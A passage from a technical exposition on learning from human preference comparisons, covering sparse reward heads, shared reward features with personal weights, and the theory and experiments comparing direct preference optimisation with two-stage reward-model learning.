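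Zhou and Biyik also used labels from crowd workers. No method predicted these labels well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent. They didn't check this by fitting one worker at a time, so careless answers could also explain the results.

The clearest advantage of the subspace method is speed. An active run took about 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for last-layer sampling, which predicted almost as well. Policies trained on the reward models from all five methods were similar in quality, and were as good as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

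The settings for noise and initial variance strongly affected the results, and Zhou and Biyik searched for good values. A user who can answer only 68 questions can't spare any for such a search.

### A frozen network with a linear head

Last-layer sampling did nearly as well as the subspace method even though it treats only the last layer as uncertain. This suggests the simpler approach of keeping a pre-trained network fixed and learning only a new last layer from the comparisons. Zhou and Biyik did something similar for camera images. They used an image network to condense ten small colour frames from 211,680 numbers to 512. They first adapted the whole network with 150 comparisons, then froze everything except the layers that compute the reward.

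In a language model, the layer before the output turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x,y)$. The reward is $\langle w, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, as in the robot experiments, except that pre-training produced the features. Fitting the weights $w$ is a logistic regression, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. But the vector is long. It has $d = 2{,}048$ entries in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta that Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) used in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*.

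In general, the best possible estimate from $n$ comparisons has an error proportional to $d/n$. This error is the squared mistake in the estimated difference between two rewards, averaged over the pairs that people compared. Doubling the number of features $d$ therefore doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same accuracy.

### How sparsity reduces the number of comparisons

People may base their choices on only a few of these features. A buyer comparing phones might look at the price, the camera and the design and ignore the place of manufacture. If only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, Yao and colleagues prove that the best possible error falls to the order of

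$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

The logarithm comes from having to find out which $k$ features matter. There are about $2^{159}$ ways to choose 20 features out of 2,048. At one bit per answer, identifying the right set takes at least 159 answers if every set is equally likely. Adding irrelevant features greatly increases the number of possible sets, but the logarithm of that number grows slowly.

Trying every set would be hopeless, so Yao and colleagues add a penalty to the logistic loss $L(w)$, averaged over the comparisons:

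$$\min_w\ L(w) + \beta\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force $\beta$, however small the weight. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the loss at a rate greater than $\beta$. The squared penalty in the maximum-margin problem rarely produces exact zeros because its pull weakens as a weight shrinks.

This estimator needs a number of comparisons proportional to $k \log d$ if the compared answers differ in enough independent ways. Without that condition, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $k = 20$ and natural logarithms, the three quantities grow as follows.

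| Features $d$ | Any weights may matter: $d$ | Best possible with 20 relevant weights: $k\log(d/k)$ | Practical estimator: $k \log d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 92 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 93 | 152 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 170 | 230 |

Each formula also has a constant factor, so these numbers show how the requirements grow, not how many comparisons are needed. The constants in the proof are so large that, even with 3,200 comparisons, the proof guarantees nothing useful for the language model's 2,048 features.

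Yao and colleagues trained the last layer of Llama on two public collections of human comparisons. With 800 comparisons, 4.2% and 4.5% of the weights were non-zero, rising to 7.2% and 7.5% (about 150 weights) with 3,200 comparisons. The penalty improved prediction accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the entire network instead, a penalty on the last layer added only 0.9%.

The share of non-zero weights doesn't measure how many features people use. Yao and colleagues set $\beta = 0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the penalty and lets more weights become non-zero. This may be why the share rose. With 154 non-zero weights, $k\log d$ is about 1,170, compared with 2,048 for $d$, a much smaller saving than in the table. Yao and colleagues also compared training with their penalty only to training without it, and a squared penalty might also have improved the predictions.

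Whether a person's reward weights are sparse depends on how the network encodes its features. Suppose a person cares only about politeness, and the network encodes politeness as the average of all 2,048 entries. Her reward then varies in a single direction, but every weight is non-zero, so the sparsity penalty doesn't help. A better method would find the directions in which people's preferences differ, which is possible if many people have answered comparisons.

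### Shared features and personal weights

Three papers from spring 2025 propose nearly the same model for this. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues write the reward of person $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle w_h, \phi_\theta(x,y)\rangle.$$

Everyone shares the network $\phi_\theta$, which computes a short list of features, and only the weights $w_h$ differ from person to person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to recommendation systems, which predict a customer's taste from the ratings of others.

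For example, suppose two features describe a chatbot's answers, detail and warmth. Ana likes detail a lot and warmth a little, with weights (3, 1). Ben likes warmth and dislikes detail, with weights (−1, 2). Answer 1 is detailed and cool (0.9, 0.2), and answer 2 is short and warm (0.3, 0.8). The table of rewards is then the product of a table of people and a table of answers:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2.9 & 1.7\\ -0.5 & 1.3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{rewards}} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{Ana, Ben}} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3\\ 0.2 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{answers 1, 2}}.$$

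Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana chooses answer 1 with probability 77% and Ben with probability 14%. A reward model that ignores who made each choice fits the average, 46%, and gives the two answers nearly equal rewards, which is wrong for both Ana and Ben.

The saving grows with the size of the table. For 1,000 people and 10,000 answers, the full table has 10 million rewards, but with two features the two smaller tables have only 22,000 entries between them. A language model can produce far too many answers to list, so Bose and colleagues replace the table of answers with a network, as Barreto and colleagues do. Training adjusts the network and everyone's weights together to minimise

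$$\sum_{h}\frac{1}{|D_h|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_h}\log\Big(1+e^{-\langle w_h,\ \phi_\theta(x,y^+)-\phi_\theta(x,y^-)\rangle}\Big),$$

where $D_h$ contains the comparisons of person $h$, who preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. This is the usual logistic loss, averaged over each person's answers so that people who answered more questions don't dominate. The data needs only one extra column, an anonymous number for the person who gave each answer.

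The learned features usually don't have names. In the example, detail and warmth would fit just as well as their sum and difference. If the sum and difference are the features, Ana's weights become (2, 1), and all her rewards stay the same. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can represent a criterion people use, but we can't distinguish the criteria from such mixtures using the comparisons alone.

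### How many comparisons a new user needs

For a new user, the features stay fixed and only her weights are unknown. In the example, suppose Cleo prefers answer 2 to answer 1. If her choices are reliable, she must give warmth a higher weight than detail. If she then prefers the more detailed of two equally warm answers, detail must have a positive weight, so two comparisons are enough to show that she likes both qualities and likes warmth more.

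Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated people. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and the number of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each property, giving 8,192 possible tastes. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, learned features from these people's comparisons of answers without access to the 13 properties. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, it predicted about 70% of their preferences correctly. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more helped only slightly.

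The large language models Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance at inferring a person's taste from the same ten examples in their prompt. Both are now old, and newer models may do better. Networks with more personal parameters also did poorly, probably because ten comparisons were too few to fit those parameters.

Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model that didn't distinguish between people, then refitted its last layer for each new person. This was no better than giving everyone the same reward. In the example, a model trained on the pooled answers of Ana and Ben could discard the difference between the two answers, because on average it barely affects the choice. Refitting the last layer can't recover information that is missing from the features the earlier layers produce.

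*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also reports that, with fewer than ten answers per user, its method's predictions scored 10–15% higher than those of a single shared reward on a standard measure of ranking quality. Separate reward models for each user did poorly because they couldn't use what people have in common.

Barreto and colleagues simulated more realistic users with published reward models, eight for one dataset and ten for another. They trained the features on all but one model and adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. The shared features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, each model reflects the average opinion of many people, and Barreto and colleagues kept only questions on which at least three models disagreed with the majority. The test therefore doesn't show how much an individual would gain on ordinary questions.

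### Where the features come from

The ten comparisons from a new user are only a small part of the data. Barreto and colleagues first trained the features on 60,829 pairs of answers ranked by other simulated people, starting from a pretrained language model. The frozen network of Yao and colleagues also depends on such pretraining. Zhou and Biyik's method is an exception, since it worked even with a random subspace and no warm-up data.

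The number of other people also matters. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a reward model's average loss in training and its average loss on the whole population. More answers from the same people can't reduce this bound to zero. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, and people's average losses have a standard deviation of 0.1. At 95% confidence, the bound for a given model can't fall below 0.27 with ten raters, however many questions each answers, but it can fall to 0.01 with 1,000 raters.

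For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comparison comes from a different person. But with only one answer from each person, a learner can't tell whether people disagree or are all indifferent and guessing. It needs at least a few answers per person to learn features that distinguish one person from another.

If a new user cares about something that the features don't capture, no choice of weights can represent that user's taste. Suppose Dan cares mainly about whether an answer cites its sources. If two answers are equally detailed and warm but only one has citations, the model gives both the same reward for any weights. If detailed answers also tend to cite sources, the fit will give detail too much weight, as with the missing clearance feature in the car example. The same limit applies to a reward network outside Zhou and Biyik's subspace, and they warn that a reduced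 subspace could neglect minority preferences.

LoRe restricts the possible tastes further, because a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With detail and warmth as the features, the model couldn't represent Ben's dislike of detail. The closest it could get is a weight of 0 on detail and 1 on warmth, which predicts that he chooses answer 1 in 35% of cases instead of 14%. It would need a third feature, such as brevity, and training would find one only if enough earlier users shared Ben's taste. If each like and dislike had its own feature, LoRe would need 26 features instead of 13 to represent every combination of them in Barreto and colleagues' experiment.

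A user's ten answers can't reveal this problem. With 32 features, some set of weights will reproduce any ten answers, as long as the ten feature differences between the paired responses are linearly independent. The fit therefore looks perfect even if the user's taste lies outside the span of the features. Ten further answers would be a fairer test, but random guessing would still get at least seven right 17% of the time.

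## Fitting the policy directly or fitting a reward first

Most of the methods so far use **two-stage learning**, fitting a reward model to the comparisons and then optimising a policy against it. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to leave out the reward model and fit the policy's parameters directly to the comparisons.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

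Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the goal of the second stage. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the language model before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

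If the policy can assign any probabilities it likes, the best one is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over all possible answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about $10^{235}$ possible answers that are 50 tokens long, so nobody can compute the sum exactly.

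Rafailov and colleagues turn the formula around and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy $\pi_\theta$ that we want to train in place of $\pi_r$ gives the DPO loss,

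$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ and the person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. This is the usual logistic loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. The policy's parameters $\theta$ are therefore also the parameters of a reward function.

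Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Best probability | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The last column equals the true reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.03 here. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the differences between answers, so someone who knew only the two policies could work out every preference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be recovered this way, up to a constant for each prompt, as long as the policy can take any form.

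During training, each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The weight on this update is proportional to $\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the other's. This factor is ½ at the start, when the policy still equals the reference, and falls to 0.02 when $d$ reaches 4. In one experiment without this weighting, the language model degenerated.

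DPO fits comparisons in the policy's parameter space, where learning failed for the maze robot in 2011. But its implicit reward takes the prompt and the answer as input and uses the weights only to compute probabilities. Two networks that give the same answers with the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if their weights differ. The tokens that the policy outputs are also the answer that people judge, with no maze in between, and their probabilities change smoothly with the weights.

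### A version for robots

A robot's actions change the situation it faces next, so applying DPO to robots requires further assumptions. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) mentions contrastive preference learning, a 2023 method by Hejna and others that assumes preferences depend on the advantage of each action. The advantage is how much better the action is than what the optimal policy achieves on average from the same state.

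This assumption makes the reward model unnecessary. If the objective pays the policy for acting randomly, with weight $\beta$, instead of penalising its distance from a reference policy, then the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ is exactly $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for the optimal policy $\pi$. Adding up these terms along two trajectories gives

$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_h\gamma^h\log\pi(a^1_h\mid s^1_h) - \beta\sum_h\gamma^h\log\pi(a^2_h\mid s^2_h)\right),$$

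and the learner can fit $\pi$ to recorded trajectories without running the robot again. The assumption about people is different from the one behind a summed reward. A robot that starts far from the exit and drives straight towards it has made only good decisions, though it may collect less reward than one that started next to the exit and dawdled.

Nika and colleagues derive another version for environments in which every action has a fixed result. It fits the policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair. These shares are much like the time shares of the 2011 robot, except that the comparisons now determine the shares themselves instead of a weight for each. Nika and colleagues use this version to extend their theory and don't test it on a robot.

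### Why the reward model looks redundant

DPO uses the same comparisons and the same model of human choice as two-stage learning, but skips the step of fitting a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions both methods return the same policy, whatever the number of comparisons and whichever answers people compared. The conditions are that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy does implicitly, and that both methods find the best fit.

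Information theory gives another reason for doubt. Two-stage learning fits a reward model to human comparisons, then uses it to score newly generated answers. These scores add no human judgement beyond the original comparisons, and the reward model may have lost some of the information those comparisons contained.

But Swamy and colleagues note that academics, companies and open-source developers have repeatedly found that the two-stage methods outperform plain DPO. At least one of the ideal conditions must therefore fail in practice.

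### Bounds in reward and policy dimension

One possibility is that the reward needs fewer parameters than the policy. Nika and colleagues study rewards $\langle\omega,\phi(x,y)\rangle$ with $d_R$ features and policies whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\langle\theta,\psi(x,y)\rangle}$ with $d_P$ features. They measure the gap, the true expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learned one. With $n$ comparisons, the part of the gap due to limited data grows as

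$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for two-stage learning} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

Both methods also lose some reward by staying close to the reference policy, and this loss is at most $\beta$ times the best policy's divergence from the reference. Two-stage learning can avoid this loss by setting $\beta$ to zero in the second stage, but DPO can't, because the other term in its gap grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. DPO's gap is smallest when $\beta = \sqrt{d_P/n}$, up to a constant, and is then proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$.

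Suppose there are 10 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 1,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, the bound on the gap is $\sqrt{10/1{,}000} = 0.1$ for two-stage learning. For DPO, the best $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is $1{,}000/(1\times 1{,}000) = 1$. Nika and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of 1 is the worst possible and the DPO bound guarantees nothing. Their DPO result also requires a minimum number of comparisons, which this example might not reach.

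The picture changes as the data grow, at least if $\beta$ stays fixed.

| Comparisons | Two-stage, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ | DPO with the best $\beta$, $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ | DPO with $\beta=1$, $d_P/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With $\beta = 1$, DPO catches up at 100,000 comparisons and is ahead after that, because its term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. This is why Nika and colleagues' bounds favour DPO when data are plentiful. But Nika and colleagues think that having fewer comparisons than dimensions is more typical of large language models.

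The faster rate arises because the regularised objective is curved around its maximum. Near the maximum, halving the error in the fitted parameters cuts the loss in objective value to a quarter. The parameter error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For two-stage learning, Nika and colleagues use a bound in which the loss is proportional to the error in the reward rather than to its square.

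But a two-stage learner with the same fixed $\beta$ maximises the same regularised objective. If its policy class is rich enough, its shortfall on that objective is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by $2\beta$, which also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. DPO's advantage with plentiful data therefore probably comes from how the bounds were derived, not from the method. Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result supports this, since neither method can improve faster than the other if both return the same policy. The last column of the table also leaves out the reward lost by staying near the reference, which doesn't shrink while $\beta$ is fixed. The difference between $d_R$ and $d_P$ is the more robust part of the comparison.

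### What a policy has to learn token by token

If a policy picks a whole answer in one step, $d_P$ need not exceed $d_R$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the linear bandit, a standard model in which the reward is $\beta\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle$ and the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\langle\theta,\psi(y)\rangle}$. The same $\theta$ solves both problems, and both methods need the same number of comparisons.

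Language models choose one token at a time, and a good choice depends on what is likely to follow. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by $e^{q/\beta}$, where $q$ is the token's value. For the last token, $q$ is the reward of the finished answer. For any earlier token $y_t$,

$$q(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q(s)/\beta}\big],$$

where $s$ is the next token, drawn from the reference policy.

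Suppose each answer has two words, the first of which is "Sure" or "Sorry". A person gives a reward of 2 if the second word is helpful and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the first word. The reference policy begins with each of these first words half the time. It continues with a helpful word 80% of the time after "Sure" and 10% of the time after "Sorry". With $\beta = 1$, the first words have the following values.

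| First word | Its own reward | Its value $q$ | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0 | $\log(0.8e^2+0.2) = 1.81$ | 79% |
| Sorry | 0 | $\log(0.1e^2+0.9) = 0.49$ | 21% |

A reward model only has to learn that a helpful second word is worth 2. A policy must also learn how much each opening is worth, given how the reference policy tends to continue from it. If the policy learned the right probabilities for the second word but left the openings at 50% each, its implicit reward for a helpful answer would be 1.51 after "Sorry" and 0.19 after "Sure", although the person likes both equally. With thousands of possible openings, the policy would have to learn thousands of these values.

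Swamy and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in general terms. Values and policies can be converted into each other with logarithms or exponentials, while getting either from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO's implicit reward is made of token values, so fitting it is as hard as learning the policy.

### The two-token task

Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about answers of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features, and the reward for the second on a single feature. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, as in the work of Yao and colleagues on sparse reward heads. But the value of the first token includes what the reference policy is likely to write next, and this can depend on all $d$ features. The squared error in the estimated differences between rewards is then of the order of

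$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for the reward model} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

With 20 relevant features out of 2,048, as in the earlier example, DPO would need about 13 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy if the constants were equal.

The theorem is narrower than these formulas suggest. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can't beat $d/n$, but their proof requires $n$ to be at least of the order of $d^2$, which is 4.2 million comparisons in this example. The rate $k\log d/n$ applies to the impractical estimator, which limits the number of non-zero weights. For the practical estimator, which uses a penalty as Yao and colleagues do, they guarantee only $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The three expressions have the following values at 4.2 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

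| Method | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, limited number of non-zero weights | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00004 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.0005 |
| Reward model, practical estimator | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.006 |

In the range where the theorem shows that DPO is slow, the guarantee for the practical reward model is even weaker. The practical estimator reaches the faster rate under Yao and colleagues' extra condition, so the weaker guarantee may reflect a limitation of the proof rather than the method's performance. The theorem also assumes that both learners are given the correct weights for the second token. It doesn't directly extend to three tokens, although Shi and colleagues expect the same effect in longer answers.

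They tested the idea on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of answer pairs labelled for which answer is better and which is safer. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting network on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, with three repetitions. As the number of comparisons fell, the reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward on both kinds of label.

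This agrees with the theory's prediction, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power for larger models. They also didn't measure whether the true preferences were sparse, so we can't tell from the experiment whether sparsity caused the difference. The experiment does support the broader claim that a separate reward model learns more from a few thousand comparisons than a policy of about the same size.

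### Rewards that are simpler than policies

Sparsity is only one way for a reward to be simple. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a particular cell of a 4×4 grid. There are 16 possible goals, so four bits identify the right one. A policy needs one of four directions in each of the other 15 cells, which can take 30 bits to specify. Most of these policies aren't optimal for any goal, and a learner that begins by fitting a reward with one goal never has to consider them. Reinforcement learning then works out the directions, which takes computation or practice but no further comparisons.

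Swamy and colleagues use a maze to make a similar point, which they propose as the main reason two-stage learning does better. The reward network may be as large as the policy network, but large networks often learn simple functions from few examples, so the advantage depends on how simple the true reward is.

They tested this on summaries of forum posts, with language models from the Pythia family of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons. To make the methods as similar as possible, they used DPO for the second stage too:

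1. They trained a reward model on the human comparisons, starting from the same network as the policy.
2. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them.
3. They ran DPO with the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as the preferred and rejected answers.

The two-stage policy and the plain DPO policy had the same starting point, optimiser, settings and number of training steps. They differed only in the pairs of summaries used for training. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and Swamy and colleagues averaged over three repetitions. The two-stage policy did clearly better. In a separate test with different amounts of data, it stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead. The reward model could also improve a finished DPO policy, although both were trained on the same comparisons.

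Experiments gave less support to several other explanations. If the extra summaries just made the optimisation easier, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result. If reward models gained more from varied data, their advantage should disappear with narrow data, but the reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the training summaries came from one policy. Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have ruled these explanations out completely.

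Separate reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than models that had to add up a score for each token, as DPO does. A reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Developers have also used reward models smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues point out that Ouyang and others in 2022 paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

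The explanation also predicts when the advantage should vanish. Swamy and colleagues tried summaries of only two words, which need hardly any planning, and the lead shrank to about one percentage point. They then replaced the human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To judge by this measure, a model must in effect contain the information in the person's summary, so producing that summary would be no harder than judging others against it. The two-stage method gave no improvement over DPO in this test.

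Both results have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The ROUGE-L test did leave room, since a second pass of plain DPO raised the score slightly, but the reward model never saw the person's summary and may have learned the measure badly. The constant lead of 10 to 12 points is also weak evidence. Swamy and colleagues' explanation predicts that the lead vanishes with enough data, so they have to assume that 93,000 comparisons are still far too few. They tested one main task and didn't measure the complexity of the rewards or the policies directly.

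Larger comparisons have had mixed results. Shi and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that compared two-stage learning with DPO. In one, by Xu and others, two-stage learning with a perfect reward signal beat DPO on Llama models. In the other, by Ivison and others, it could beat DPO with a good reward model. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO did better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and had only three rounds of training. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found DPO at least as good as PPO at summaries and dialogue. None of these studies varied only the simplicity of the reward, so they can't show why one method won.

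### Four cases of misspecification

Two-stage learning depends on a reward model that can represent what people want. Shi and colleagues examine what happens, even with unlimited comparisons, when the reward model can't do this or the policy can't represent the best behaviour. Their example has three actions, which we can picture as three styles of answer.

A chatbot can be formal, casual or an awkward mixture of the two. People give the formal and casual styles a reward of 1 and the mixture a reward of 0. The only feature is formality, which is 1 for formal, −1 for casual and 0 for the mixture. The reference policy uses each style a third of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$.

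A reward linear in formality can't rank both pure styles above the mixture. A positive weight ranks the formal style above the mixture and the casual style below it, and a negative weight does the reverse. The best fit is a weight of zero, which gives all three styles the same reward. A policy whose probabilities depend only on formality has the same problem when DPO fits it to the comparisons. The table shows the resulting score, which is the true expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

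| What formality limits | Two-stage learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Only the policy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Only the reward | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If only the policy is limited, two-stage learning still finds the true reward. Its policy can't favour both good styles at once, so it favours one and almost never produces the mixture. DPO is fitted to the comparisons for both styles, which leaves it at the reference policy, still producing the mixture a third of the time. If only the reward is limited, the first stage of two-stage learning fails to capture the preference, so the second has nothing to optimise, while DPO with an unrestricted policy learns to avoid the mixture.

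Shi and colleagues prove that two-stage learning does at least as well as DPO when the reward class is correct and the policy class is limited, and no better than DPO when the reward class is limited and the policy class is sufficient. The two methods do equally well when both classes are limited in the same way, but either method can do better when the limits differ.

Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the policy's current answers, helps only in some of these cases. It can beat both other methods when the two classes share the same limits, because it concentrates the fit on answers the policy gives. When only the policy is limited, even carefully choosing which answers to compare doesn't close the gap in some problems.

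Shi and colleagues imitated these cases on GPT-2 Large. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and the reward model by freezing everything except the last block and the output layer. They then compared two-stage learning with online DPO, using an existing model that scores harmlessness as the true reward. Two-stage learning did better when only the policy was limited. DPO did better when only the reward model was limited, and also when both were, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model in that case. When only the policy was limited, two-stage learning used the true reward instead of a learned one, so the result shows the effect of limiting the policy but not how well a reward model would have learned from real comparisons.

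### An error that more comparisons don't remove

Nika and colleagues quantify how a limited reward class affects two-stage learning. If the best linear reward is off by up to $\varepsilon$, their bound grows by $2\varepsilon$, regardless of $n$. If the policy class contains the best regularised policy, DPO's bound instead has a term proportional to $\beta$, which shrinks as more data allow a smaller $\beta$.

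Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 in the earlier example with 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features. At 1,000 comparisons, again omitting constants, the bounds are 0.2 for two-stage learning and 1 for DPO with the best $\beta$. They are equal at about 81,000 comparisons. At ten million, DPO's bound is 0.01, while the two-stage bound remains just above 0.1. The two methods now approach different policies, so DPO's advantage here doesn't depend on different rates of convergence, unlike its apparent advantage with a correct reward class.

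A designer can also remove the error by giving the reward model more features or a larger network, but it then needs more comparisons. Switching to DPO also requires more comparisons, because the policy class must be rich enough to represent token values as well as the reward. Shi and colleagues expect a policy to fall short of its target more easily than a reward model of the same size. The designer of the car whose reward omitted clearance would have the same choice. A policy network that receives the distance to obstacles can learn from comparisons to slow down near them, even if nobody listed clearance as a feature. However, people would have to compare enough runs to teach it how fast to drive in each situation.
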